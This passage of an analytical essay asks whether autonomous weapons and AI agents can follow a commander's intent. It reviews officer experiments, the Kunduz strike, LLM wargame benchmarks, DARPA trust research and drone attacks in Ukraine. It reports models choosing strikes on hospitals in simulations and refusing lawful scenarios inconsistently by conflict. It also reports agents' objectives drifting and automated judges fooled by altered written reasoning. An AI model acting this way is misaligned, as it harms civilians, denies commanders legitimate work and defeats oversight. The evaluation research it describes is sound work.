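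Heller's original charge does fit some critics. He quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who credits people with a "tremendously sophisticated and powerful capacity" to read one another's intentions. That is a claim about how well people perform, and the experiments count against it. Anyone who predicts that machines will choose worse than soldiers needs to know how well real soldiers choose. But Schwarz and Renic are right that Heller had much less evidence about machines than about people. Comparing the error rates of an exhausted recruit under fire and a scanner in a shopping mall is pointless because their jobs are so different.

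One of Heller's better arguments for machines doesn't apply to a commander's intent. He points out that the laws of war mostly depend on what a soldier can see. An enemy in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking, and one who wants to surrender has to show it, for instance by raising his hands. A machine that recognises uniforms and raised hands could therefore apply much of the law without understanding anyone. But a commander's purpose isn't visible, which was the munition's problem at the south bridge.

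### Sixteen company commanders

Lawrence Shattuck, who taught behavioural science at West Point, tested whether officers do what their own commander wants, which none of those experiments measured. He reported the results with David Woods of Ohio State University in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (2000).

Four active-duty US Army battalions took part, each with its commander and four company commanders. A battalion has several hundred soldiers, and a company has perhaps a hundred. Shattuck gave each battalion commander an order from a fictional brigade. The commander and staff turned it into an order for the battalion, with a statement of intent, and issued it to the company commanders, who then wrote orders for their own companies and briefed the battalion commander on them. The company commanders thought the whole exercise was practice in writing orders.

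After reading these orders, Shattuck wrote two reports for each battalion, each describing events that disrupted its plan. In one, the company could not complete its task but could still help achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, the company finished its task unexpectedly easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion's statement of intent contained enough information to work out a good answer in both cases.

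Each battalion commander explained how the company commanders should respond. The company commanders then read the reports and thought aloud on video about what they would do. The battalion commanders watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched their intent, and former battalion commanders watched as neutral observers.

With 16 officers and two reports each, there were 32 responses. The battalion commanders judged that 17 (53%) matched their intent. Shattuck and Woods thought this was too generous. In three of the 17 cases, the company commander had misread the information and chosen to stay put, which happened to be what the battalion commander wanted. In three others, the company commander's decision differed substantially from the battalion commander's, but the battalion commander accepted it because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six,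 11 responses (34%) matched.

People usually quote the 34%, which better measures how often officers understood what their commander wanted. It is probably also the better guide to how they would do next time, since they couldn't count on being lucky again. But the test for following intent also counts lucky successes, and the commanders endorsed all 17, so by that test the officers succeeded about half the time.

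Even 17 may be too low. Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence researcher, points out in a chapter of Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008) that the battalion commanders seem to have compared each response with the particular action they had expected. Some of the other 15 responses may have been acceptable ways to serve the same purpose. If so, Shattuck partly measured how well officers could guess the action their commander had in mind, which mission command doesn't require.

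### Why the responses failed

The officers who matched their commander's intent first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They then referred to the battalion's order and its statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before acting.

The officers who failed mostly didn't mention the statement of intent. Some misjudged the tactics, including one who chose to move the company when there was no time to finish the move. A few refused to act until they had more information, and others had the information but didn't use it to revise their picture of the battle. Some kept rigidly to their procedures although the situation was plainly new. When something serious happened on a neighbouring part of the battlefield, these officers stuck to their assigned mission even though this endangered the battalion's aim.

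That last group carried on with the task, as critics expect a machine to do, even though they had its purpose in writing. The munition at the south bridge never had that information. Shattuck and Woods relate this to earlier research on nuclear power stations, which found that operators sometimes kept following a rule after events had made it useless, and sometimes improvised without knowing enough to do it well. Teaching officers to show more initiative might reduce the first error but increase the second.

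Shattuck saw no sign that company commanders who had served longer under their battalion commanders understood them better. Their time together ranged from one week to 21 months. With only 16 officers, he could easily have missed a modest effect.

Commanders deserve some of the blame too. In *Commander's Intent Redux*, the Canadian infantry officer Rolls reports that the psychologist Gary Klein studied statements of intent that US Army units wrote during training, and found that only 19% gave the purpose of the mission. Neither an officer nor a machine could follow a purpose that nobody wrote down. Rolls wants armies to drop the separate paragraph on intent and put a clear purpose in the mission statement instead.

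Shattuck and Woods also cite a study that weakens the case for replacing people with rules. The technicians in the study worked with an expert system, a program that applied specialists' rules to a problem. In 78% of cases, the correct way to solve the problem departed from the program's planned steps, so the technicians had to supply knowledge that the program lacked.

### How far the 34% goes

Thirty-two responses is a very small sample. If the responses had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 36% to 69% for the battalion commanders' own count and about 20% to 52% for the stricter one. The real uncertainty is larger because each officer answered twice and each group of four officers shared a commander.

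The experiment also took place in garrison, where the officers were not under fire and had about a week to prepare their orders. Heller's evidence suggests they would have done worse when exhausted and frightened. But an officer in the field could have talked the problem over with a deputy or radioed the battalion, and might have done better.

Shattuck designed every report to break the plan, so the results don't show that officers ignore their commander's intent two-thirds of the time in ordinary operations. He also didn't test orders that events had overtaken, like those at the bridges. In both kinds of report the battalion commander's purpose still applied, and the officers had to find another way to serve it. An officer might be good at finding a new way to reach a goal but bad at noticing when the goal no longer applies, or good at noticing but bad at finding a new way.

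Later researchers have also studied how well commanders convey their intent to subordinates, but the studies Stewart describes used different methods. In an Australian army experiment, Peter Murphy gave a brigade commander and the subordinate commanders short descriptions of events and asked them to rank four possible reactions. In one case, three subordinates largely agreed with one another but not with their superior. The sample was too small for a formal analysis.

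Andrew Leggatt had over 100 people in a multinational headquarters mark statements about their commander's intent as true or false. Those in the teams closest to the commander in the organisation did best, mainly because they were better at rejecting false statements. People from countries where English wasn't the main language did worse but were just as confident. In a joint US and Singaporean experiment using a version of Leggatt's method, teams with more sophisticated command software understood the intent less well than teams with basic tools.

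*Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014), a US Army study of 166 soldiers in 49 teams, offers some hope that practice helps. Leaders described a situation, asked a series of "what if" questions, and discussed the answers with their subordinates. After a session of about two hours, subordinates' questionnaire answers were closer to their leader's than before. But the study had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from answering similar questions twice. Nobody checked whether these soldiers later acted as their leader wanted when a plan failed. None of these studies repeats Shattuck's experiment, and Rolls was still quoting the 34% in 2025.

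### Acting under orders

Orders may also weaken how responsible people feel for what they do. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. Asking people about it directly is unreliable, so experimenters often ask them to estimate the short time between an action and its result. People tend to judge this interval as shorter when they act voluntarily, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

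In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim. Sometimes the commander ordered the agent to give the victim a painful shock, and sometimes the agent was free to choose. Agents had a weaker sense of agency when they acted under orders. Commanders' sense of agency also fell when they had someone else deliver the shocks.

*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* compares civilians with junior officer cadets. The civilians showed the usual drop in sense of agency under orders. The cadets' estimates were about the same whether they obeyed or chose freely, because their sense of agency was already low when they chose freely. The researchers suspect that the military environment caused this, since they found no sign that personality did. A section leader used to a low sense of agency might be slower to recognise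 that there is a decision to make about the column at the bridge.

That last step is a guess, because these experiments measured estimates of time, not how well anyone followed intent. They also used coercive orders, which told people exactly what to do to someone. Orders under mission command are less specific, so they may be closer to the free-choice condition. Coercion also doesn't affect everyone equally. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, a later study in the same line of research, looks at how some people keep their sense of agency and responsibility when coerced.

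### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Doctors Without Borders (2016) counts 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. Major General William Hickman led the official inquiry, which the US military published in redacted form as *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, 2016).

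The gunship was supporting US special forces and their Afghan partners. Its crew mistook the hospital for a Taliban-controlled site 400 metres away, according to a US Central Command summary quoted in Gawker's *U.S. Military Attributes Doctors Without Borders Hospital Bombing to "Fog of War"*. The summary attributes the attack to human errors, made worse by failures of procedure and equipment, and mentions fatigue and the high pace of operations. *Human Error Mostly to Blame for Deadly Hospital Attack* (Hlad, 2015) reported that the crew had also taken off 69 minutes early.

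The US military had information that could have prevented the attack on the Kunduz hospital, but the people in the aircraft and at headquarters did not stop it in time. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that MSF had given US commanders the hospital's coordinates well beforehand, and that its officials telephoned and emailed commanders during the attack. The Pentagon says the gunship fired for 29 minutes. MSF says the attack lasted more than an hour, according to GBH's *Attack on MSF Hospital a Tragic but Avoidable Accident, Pentagon Finds* (2015).

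Heller uses Kunduz as an example of two biases at once, drawing on the legal scholar Peter Margulies. The Americans took an arch on the hospital as confirmation that it was the Taliban building, which had a similar one. But arches are common in the area, so the match was very weak evidence.

The crew at Kunduz were trying to carry out an order that was still current, but they attacked the wrong building. They still failed to follow the intent behind the order, because no commander who knew that the building was a hospital would have endorsed the attack. Kunduz therefore supports Heller's point about perception better than Shattuck's point about interpretation.

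Whether a machine would have done better depends on how it chose its target. A munition with accurate coordinates for the Taliban site would probably have hit it. One that searched for a large building with an arch might have picked the hospital, as the crew did. Software like Arkin's ethical governor could have blocked the strike if someone had entered the hospital's location and the aircraft's equipment had been working. An army could give a human crew the same check without letting a machine choose the target.

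### What would justify a replacement

The evidence that people fail makes it reasonable to try machines, but it doesn't show that machines fail less. In Shattuck's study, officers matched the battalion commanders' intent in 11 of 32 cases. Shattuck tested no machine, so the study can't show whether software would have done better or worse.

A fair comparison would give the officers and a program the same task. Researchers could give the program the battalion's order and the report that made the plan unworkable, then mix its answers with the officers' and have the battalion commander judge them all without knowing who wrote which. This would give some evidence about planning but little about spotting a retreat through a drone's camera, so each use of a machine would need its own test. Machine error rates on tasks of this kind are a separate body of evidence.

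Marta Bo, a legal scholar whose reply to Heller appears in Harvard National Security Journal's *Heller Symposium*, objects that such comparisons lack good statistics on human targeting errors. Heller answers with laboratory studies and figures on how accurately soldiers shoot. Bo's objection is stronger for comparisons of how well humans and machines follow intent, since the most direct human figure comes from 16 officers. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* goes further and argues that machine reliability cannot be compared directly with human reliability, because a machine's reliability depends on who uses it and where. That is a good reason to test the weapon together with its operators in realistic conditions, but an army choosing between a section of soldiers and a munition for a bridge still has to compare them somehow.

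### When every copy fails at once

Average error rates also don't show whether errors happen together. Suppose a town has several bridges and the enemy can retreat as long as one stays open. The brigade wants the enemy to leave, but the order to block the bridges is still in force. To use invented figures, each infantry section has a 30% chance of wrongly blocking its bridge, independently of the others, while each munition has only a 10% chance. The munitions all run the same software and detect much the same thing, so on a given night they are either all right or all wrong.

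| Number of bridges | Chance that sections block them all | Chance that munitions block them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10% |

With ten bridges, the sections wrongly block three on an average night and the munitions only one. If each blocked bridge does the same harm, the munitions are better. But if the brigade can live with a few blocked bridges and blocking all ten would be a disaster, the sections are far safer. At least one section will almost certainly let the enemy through, whereas on one night in ten the munitions will block every bridge and trap the enemy.

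The table understates the chance that the soldiers all fail together, because their errors aren't independent either. They learn the same doctrine and read the same orders. If the brigade's order is so badly worded on one night in twenty that every section misunderstands it, the chance that they block all ten bridges is at least 5%, however well they do on other nights. The three Australian officers who agreed with one another but not with their superior are a small example of this. Heller also describes groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group under stress stop considering alternatives.

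Copies of one program share their faults more completely than soldiers do, though they don't always fail together, because one may have a clearer view than another. An enemy who learns how to fool one munition can probably fool the rest the same night. The section leaders at ten bridges have different experience, so they may not all fall for the same trick. An army could reduce the risk by using systems from different makers, though these might share faults if the makers trained them on the same data. It could also keep soldiers at some of the bridges.

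An advantage of shared faults is that engineers who find one can correct it in every copy. Heller thinks armies will find it much easier to improve their machines than their soldiers, and he is probably right about this. But unless testing has already revealed the fault, the correction will come too late for the night when it first appears. Running a thousand copies through the same simulated retreat would be a poor test, because they would mostly respond in the same way. Testers would need to simulate many different retreats, including some that the software's designers had not thought of.

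## How well machines follow intent in tests and in the field

Simulating many retreats would show testers what a munition does in each one, but they would need the commander to tell them what it should have done. A fair test of whether a machine follows intent needs a commander's stated intent, a plan for achieving it, a change that makes the plan unworkable, and the same commander's verdict on the machine's response.

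A test of whether machines follow intent needs four parts, and leaving out any of them makes the test easier or changes what it measures. Without a stated intent, testers can only judge a machine's general good sense. Without a plan, the machine has nothing to depart from. If nothing disrupts the plan, the machine can pass just by following it. If someone other than the person who stated the intent judges the result, the machine may lose marks for serving a purpose that the judge doesn't share. Shattuck and Woods reported an exercise with all four parts, but it involved 16 company commanders and no machines.

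A fair test also needs missions in which the order still makes sense, because a test made up entirely of outdated orders can favour a weapon that fails more often overall. Suppose that the order becomes outdated in 50 missions out of 1,000. A weapon that always obeys fails in those 50. A more adaptable weapon detects 90% of the outdated orders but also abandons 10% of the sound ones. It fails in only 5 of the 50 missions with outdated orders, but in 95 of the other 950. That makes 100 failures, twice as many as the obedient weapon. To do better, it would have to abandon fewer than about 5% of the sound orders.

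### Ninety simulated crises

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three language models act as governments in 90 simulated crises, 30 per model. Each crisis involved six invented nations, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each nation chose up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes, and then received a summary of what the others had done.

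At least one nation attacked a purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in 16.7% of the crises with Gemini-2.5, about a third of those with GPT-4o and 66.7% of those with LLaMA-3.1. Such strikes were a small share of the actions possible in a crisis. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 per crisis, about 1.4% of the 252 actions that the six nations can take at most. Even a few attacks on hospitals are too many, though, and the expected civilian harm per strike rose as the crises went on. Drinkall acknowledges that the list of actions may have encouraged aggression, since half of the options were strikes.

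The study has very little of what a fair test needs. The nations had profiles and the situation kept changing, but no commander gave an order, so there was no intent to follow or misread. Counting attacks on hospitals can reveal gross failures that hardly any commander would endorse, but not a failure like the one at the south bridge, where attacking and holding fire were both lawful.

One action in the simulation was to strike a bridge on a supply route, which Drinkall classed as a "dual-use" target because civilians and armies both use bridges. All three models chose dual-use targets about 15 to 17 times per crisis. Whether such a strike helps a commander depends on whether the commander will soon need the bridge, and the simulation included nobody who could answer that. It also had no human players for comparison, which Drinkall recommends adding in future work. Newer models have replaced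 all three, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

### Wars with the names removed

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models in January and February 2026. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, replaced the names of countries and places, and threw out scenarios that a model seemed to have memorised. Each model took the role of a commander and wrote a course of action. The researchers gave it up to ten points for its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of its own troops, then converted the points to a score between 0 and 1. They also measured how often the models kept within the laws of war in scenarios where those laws were at stake.

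| Models | Decision quality, open country | Decision quality, cities | Legal compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three commercial models | 0.88–0.94 | 0.71–0.80 | 85.0–92.0% |
| Three large open-source models | 0.79–0.85 | 0.59–0.64 | 75.6–82.2% |
| Three small models | 0.33–0.39 | 0.11–0.16 | 31.0–38.5% |

The gap between large and small models matters for a weapon that loses its link, because it can then use only the model it carries. Li and colleagues ran the small models on a gaming laptop to imitate a computer in the field, and compressed them to make them faster. At the strongest compression, Llama-3.2-3B's legal compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%, and it still took an average of 17 seconds to produce a decision. That might be fast enough for a slow column of tanks, but not for an incoming missile. An army that tests its drones with a large model at headquarters may therefore learn little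 about what they will do when the link fails.

Li and colleagues then made the scenarios harder by deleting sentences or by replacing facts with conflicting reports. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, scored 0.84 with the full scenario, 0.74 with 40% of the sentences missing, and 0.52 with 60% missing. Conflicting reports lowered scores more, and with 40% of the facts replaced, it scored 0.48. Models that lacked information mostly didn't become more cautious or ask for clarification. If the scenario still gave troop numbers, they often just compared those. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the others.

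This part of the study bears most directly on overtaken orders. At three in the morning, the order at the south bridge implies that reserves are on their way into the town, while the direction of the vehicles implies the opposite. A model that resolves this conflict by ignoring one of the signs might attack the column. Human operators do something similar when they stick to the first signs they saw. But the fall in scores doesn't show that the models coped worse than people would. Anyone who lost 60% of a briefing would write a worse plan, and Li and colleagues didn't give the scenarios to any officers for comparison.

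The study also differs from a fair test because the models acted as commanders, so they weren't trying to serve anyone else's intent. They wrote new plans and never had to abandon one, and information was missing or conflicting from the start.

The judges were three language models rather than a commander, and they used checklists that experts in military law had helped to design. All three were also among the nine models under test, which could have biased the results, although the checklists left less room for bias. In a trial on 27 scenarios, model judges agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time with the checklists and 71.1% without them.

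A checklist makes the marking more consistent, but it applies a single standard for a good decision. Two of the ten points were for protecting friendly troops, and a commander who needs a bridge held even if it means heavy losses might weigh their protection very differently.

GPT-5.4 Pro also refused 18.4% of the scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%. All the commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. A soldier who refuses an unlawful order has judged the order itself, whereas these refusals seem to have depended on which war the scenario involved. A commander therefore could not rely on such a model to carry out lawful orders or to reject unlawful ones.

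Li and colleagues found that a simple change, letting models reason at length before answering, raised legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models that could do so, apparently because they wrote out the legal limits before choosing. Restating the commander's purpose might similarly help models follow intent. The officers who succeeded in Shattuck's exercise had referred back to their commander's statement of intent, and an engineer could easily test requiring a model to restate the purpose before every strike. Companies have released stronger models since February, so the scores are already out of date.

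### Matching a particular person

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has a programme called In the Moment, in which researchers try to make an AI system decide as a particular trusted person would. DARPA (2022) planned a numerical score for how closely an algorithm's decisions match a person's, intended to predict whether people will trust the algorithm. The programme began with battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. These decisions often have no single right answer and experts disagree about them (*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, 2025), so researchers can't simply mark the responses right or wrong.

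Researchers have handled this by measuring people's priorities. In a triage test in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), each possible answer has a label, such as high or low aversion to risk, and the model must choose the answer that fits a given type of person. In *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the software company Kitware describes a more elaborate system it built for the programme. A language model rates how strongly each option reflects each priority, and a simple calculation then picks the option closest to the person's profile.

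*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 military medical staff. The researchers measured each person's priorities, such as how far they would favour casualties from their own unit, and whether they would keep searching for more casualties or stay with the ones they had. The staff then saw decisions by several AI systems, some set to match their priorities and some not, and rated their trust in each. Trust rose modestly with the closeness of the match. The correlation was about 0.22, so the match accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

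When the staff had to choose between a matched system and an ordinary one, they chose the matched system 85% of the time, which is the goal Kitware gives for the programme's second phase, up from 60%. Both options were AI systems, so the result doesn't show that anyone would hand a decision to a machine instead of a colleague.

British medics took part in trials of the same methods in October 2025. They judged whether they would delegate to a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI system, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an announcement by the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl. The announcement includes no results. Hiding the fact that a machine is involved is a good idea in any such comparison, because people may judge the same decision differently if they know a machine made it.

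In the Moment comes closer than the two benchmarks to meeting the fourth part of a fair test, because the people whose priorities the AI copies also judge its decisions. But they rate their trust in the AI, and someone can trust a system that shares their values even when it misreads the situation. The programme also deals with lasting tendencies, though a commander's intent may apply for only one night. A profile might show that the brigade commander usually lets a beaten enemy go, which would give a munition a useful starting point for estimating what the commander wants. It would not show that tonight is an exception because those tanks are due to join another battle.

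### When a good decision and a misreading look alike

Even a test with all four parts could pass a machine that has misunderstood its orders. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and examined whether these practices would work for AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools and memory. They leave out narrow rule-based systems, so their argument doesn't cover the munition at the south bridge as it stands, but it would cover command software that gives the munition its tasks.

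Many established tests assume that a system keeps the same objective throughout. But agents can undergo objective drift, in which the goal they pursue gradually shifts away from the one they were given. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which agents drifted under pressure or during long tasks, and others in which agents with high success rates recovered badly when someone changed the goal halfway through. Developers also have trouble testing the underlying models. Richard and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their own evaluation programmes in July 2026, in incidents involving cyber capabilities.

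In one invented example, software coordinates several levels of command and reorders priorities by itself as the situation changes. It might do so because new intelligence has arrived, as its designers want, or because it has misinterpreted the commander's intent. The new list could be identical in both cases, so the commander can't tell from the list which one happened. Units lower down then get new tasks based on that list.

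The same thing could happen at the bridge. Suppose two improved munitions both let the retreating column cross. The first correctly infers that the order no longer serves its purpose. The second has a fault that ends its mission whenever the radio goes dead. A tester who watched only this retreat would pass them both, and so would the brigade commander, who wanted the column to leave. The fault would become apparent on the first night when the radio failed and the reserves really were coming.

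Because the officers had thought aloud, Shattuck could identify those who had succeeded by luck. Testers can also read a machine's written reasoning, but that evidence is easier to distort. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised automated judges' false approval rate by up to 90%.

Testing in pairs is a better way to tell understanding from luck. The tester repeats a scenario with one fact changed, so that the correct reading and the suspected misreading call for different actions. For example, sending reserves towards the town with the radio still dead would reveal the second munition's misreading at once. But the tester has to suspect a particular misreading before designing the pair. Testers can't foresee every misunderstanding, just as critics of preset rules say planners can't foresee every situation.

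Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record doesn't support broad claims about how such a system will behave, which would include the claim that it follows intent. They think testing could still support four narrower claims, if the methods mature:

- **The system is reliable in a stated role under stated conditions.** Makers of driverless cars do this by listing the roads, weather and speeds their cars can handle. An army could do it for one kind of mission, such as blocking a bridge at night. It is harder in war, because an enemy will try to push the system outside the list.
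- **The system reached its decision by acceptable steps.** Testers would examine the sources it consulted, the tools it used and the order in which it acted, as well as the final answer. This would catch some lucky successes.
- **The system cannot break certain limits.** Separate software can check each action before it happens and block a strike outside the assigned area, for example. A mission goal in ordinary language is too loose to check in this way.
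- **Its behaviour varies by a known amount.** An agent can act differently in two runs that start identically, so testers have to repeat each run many times.

Measuring rare failures takes many test runs. A munition that wrongly attacks the retreating column in one run out of ten will pass three runs in a row 73% of the time. To be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of runs, testers would need 299 runs without a failure, and that result would apply only to the retreat they had simulated.

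Test results can also become outdated, because command software that retains information from earlier operations may behave differently after a month in service even if nobody has changed its code. As one remedy, Richard and colleagues discuss keeping a frozen copy of the tested system, giving it some of the same inputs as the system in service and looking for differences. This is less of a problem for a single-use munition that starts every mission in the same state.

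Their conclusions are based on descriptions of systems and testing methods, along with about a dozen interviews, and they tested nothing themselves. Militaries may also have better methods that are secret. But the point about misreadings doesn't depend on an experiment, because when two goals call for the same action, no one can tell from the action alone which goal produced it.

### Two attacks in Ukraine

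Autonomous drones have probably already killed people in Ukraine on at least two occasions. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes the first as an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which ten Ukrainian drones struck a field and killed at least two combatants. People chose the area, and AI identified the targets within it. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of the result, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

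If that account is accurate, the instructions specified little more than a place. They would have matched the intent of a commander who wanted everyone in the field dead, but only for as long as the commander wanted that. A manufacturer's remark isn't a technical specification, though, and the drones may have had limits that Kokhanovskyy didn't mention. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes the targeting as free of human intervention but doesn't say whether anyone could have called the drones back.

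More is known about the second attack. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian fixed-wing drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes the drone as guided entirely by an experimental AI system. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which draws on the same investigation, reports that Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage nevertheless concluded that operators had directed the drone to a specific place.

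According to Digi.no's Norwegian news report *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, the operators programmed an approximate target, such as a petrol station, and once the drone arrived, its software could recognise propane tanks and steer towards them without a pilot. Investigators had unusually direct evidence of this because they found unencrypted, still readable object-recognition code in the wreckage, as Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. The code ran on a small Nvidia computer that, as Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, is not sold in Russia but is available from resellers.

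The drone failed to clear a building on its way to the tanks and exploded near civilians sheltering there. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, forensic analysis showed that it had no link to an operator. Without a link, nobody could have recalled it in response to new information.

These deaths aren't good evidence that autonomous weapons can't follow intent. The drone hit a building on its way to the target, a flying error that a human pilot could also make. No account of the attack mentions a change that made the order out of date. The Russian commander's purpose is unknown, and most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia.

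The attack is better evidence about the conditions in which armies will use these weapons. Unlike almost all of today's autonomous weapons, the one used in this attack entered a city with nobody able to intervene. Much like the munition at the south bridge, it had a location to search and a type of object to look for, and it would have flown on even if the reason for the attack had disappeared on the way.

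### Officers and machines under the same commander

None of these studies gave officers and machines the same broken plan and asked the same commander to judge their responses. A study that did this could build on Shattuck's exercise.

The battalion commanders would write their orders and statements of intent as before. Researchers would then write reports of what happened next. Besides broken plans like Shattuck's, these should include orders that events have made obsolete, orders that have become self-defeating, and ordinary missions where the right response is to carry on. Before seeing any responses, each commander would list the results they would accept. This would answer Stewart's complaint that Shattuck's commanders seemed to be looking for one particular action.

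Each report should get responses from at least three sources. Company commanders would respond as they did in the original. A language model would respond to the same order and report in two versions, one that runs at headquarters and one small enough for a weapon to carry. The third source would be preset rules that officers wrote before the reports existed. Including the rules would directly test the critics' main claim by showing how often a good planner's forecast fails.

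Shattuck's commanders watched videos of their officers thinking aloud, which in a test with machines would reveal which responses came from people. To keep the judging blind, every participant could instead submit a short order in a fixed format, stating who does what and when. A separate panel could read the reasoning later and mark the lucky successes, so that the results included success rates with and without them, like the 53% and 34% in the original study.

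Researchers could also have a commander issue the same task twice with different purposes. In one version the brigade wants to take the town, and in the other it wants to destroy the enemy's tanks. Sensors would detect the same things in both versions. A participant that responded to the enemy's retreat in the same way both times would have ignored the intent, even if the response looked sensible in each case.

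The exercise would have to be much larger than Shattuck's. If officers matched their commander's intent half the time and a machine did so 70% of the time, researchers would need about 93 independent responses from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and Shattuck had 32. They would need more battalions and a wider range of reports, because running the program thousands of times on the same two reports wouldn't make up for the small sample.

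Some of the officers should also respond at three in the morning, at the end of a field exercise, since that is when the section leader at the north bridge would have to decide. If the tired officers did no better than the rules their colleagues had written the day before, it would be much harder to argue that a weapon with preset rules is worse at following intent than the soldiers it would replace.

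## Whether the commander's judgement can replace the soldier's

The comparison between officers and machines would matter less if the weapon never had to judge anything. Some defenders of autonomous weapons think a commander can ensure this by judging the situation well before launch and limiting the weapon to a place and time in which the order is unlikely to become outdated. Nobody would then need a section leader's judgement at three in the morning, because no weapon would still be acting on the previous evening's orders.

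Even Lieblich accepts this for bullets, because circumstances hardly change before a bullet lands. An army could try to plan each autonomous mission so that circumstances change less before it ends.

### A shorter window at the south bridge

Suppose the munition takes off at ten in the evening, dawn comes at six, and each hour brings a 10% chance that something overtakes the order. The rate is invented, and a real one would change during the night. The chance that the order still makes sense after *t* hours is 0.9 to the power *t*, which gives these figures for different time windows:

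| Length of window | Chance that the order lapses within it | Munitions needed to cover the night |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 57% | 1 |
| 2 hours | 19% | 4 |
| 1 hour | 10% | 8 |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 16 |
| 10 minutes | 1.7% | 48 |

The chance that the order lapses before dawn is 57%, however many munitions the brigade uses and however short their windows are. But if it does lapse, a single eight-hour munition will go on searching for about four and a half hours on average, and a half-hour munition for about fifteen minutes.

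That assumes the brigade learns of the change and stops launching. In the example, the enemy starts to leave at three, just as the munition launched at half past two expires. The section leader at the north bridge can see the retreat but has no radio, so unless the news arrives some other way, the commander will launch another munition, which will hit the retreating column. If the latest report from the town is three hours old, the chance that the order lapses before a half-hour munition expires is about 31%, because the order will have had three and a half hours to go out of date.

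Restricting the munition to a smaller area helps less. A planner could limit it to the deck of the bridge, which would protect anyone on the approaches but not the retreating column, which has to cross the deck. An order can also lapse because of something many miles away, such as a decision by the division to bypass the town.

Limiting the munition to half an hour makes it considerably less useful militarily. If the brigade can spare only one, and the reserves are equally likely to cross at any point in the night, the munition will miss them fifteen times out of sixteen. If the bridge is twenty minutes' flight from the launcher, only ten minutes remain for searching. The brigade could wait until scouts report that the reserves are moving, but then it needs scouts with a working radio and uses the munition much like an ordinary missile. It gives up long searches, out of contact, for targets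 that appear rarely and briefly, such as a radar that its crew switches on only when aircraft come near. Armies buy loitering munitions largely for that kind of search.

The restriction would still allow some long missions, such as guarding a ship against missiles, because their purpose rarely lapses. The commander therefore has to consider how quickly the purpose could lapse as well as how long the weapon will run, since operating it for an hour over a collapsing front may be riskier than operating it for a week beside a quiet anchorage.

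Critics can reply that "unlikely to be overtaken" is another forecast, made by the same sort of planner who never thought of a retreat. That is true, but this forecast is easier because the planner needs to know only how often orders of this kind go out of date, not how it would happen. A staff could estimate that frequency from past operations, though the estimate would be of little use in a new kind of war.

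### The tracking condition

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft, proposed a test for meaningful human control over autonomous systems that helps show what happens to that control after launch. The test doesn't assume that somebody has to be steering the system. Its tracking condition requires the system to be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Its tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and to appreciate their own responsibility for it.

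They adapted the idea from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who think people are responsible for actions produced by a process that responds to reasons. A process responds to reasons if different reasons would have led to different behaviour. A thermostat hung above the oven may happen to keep the kitchen comfortable on a given day, but it isn't responding to the temperature of the room.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were mainly concerned with moral reasons, but the test also works for a commander's intent. The munition at the south bridge fails the test all night, even while the order still makes sense, because it would attack in the same way if the commander's reason for the order no longer applied. The section leader passes, at least while awake and thinking about the order's purpose.

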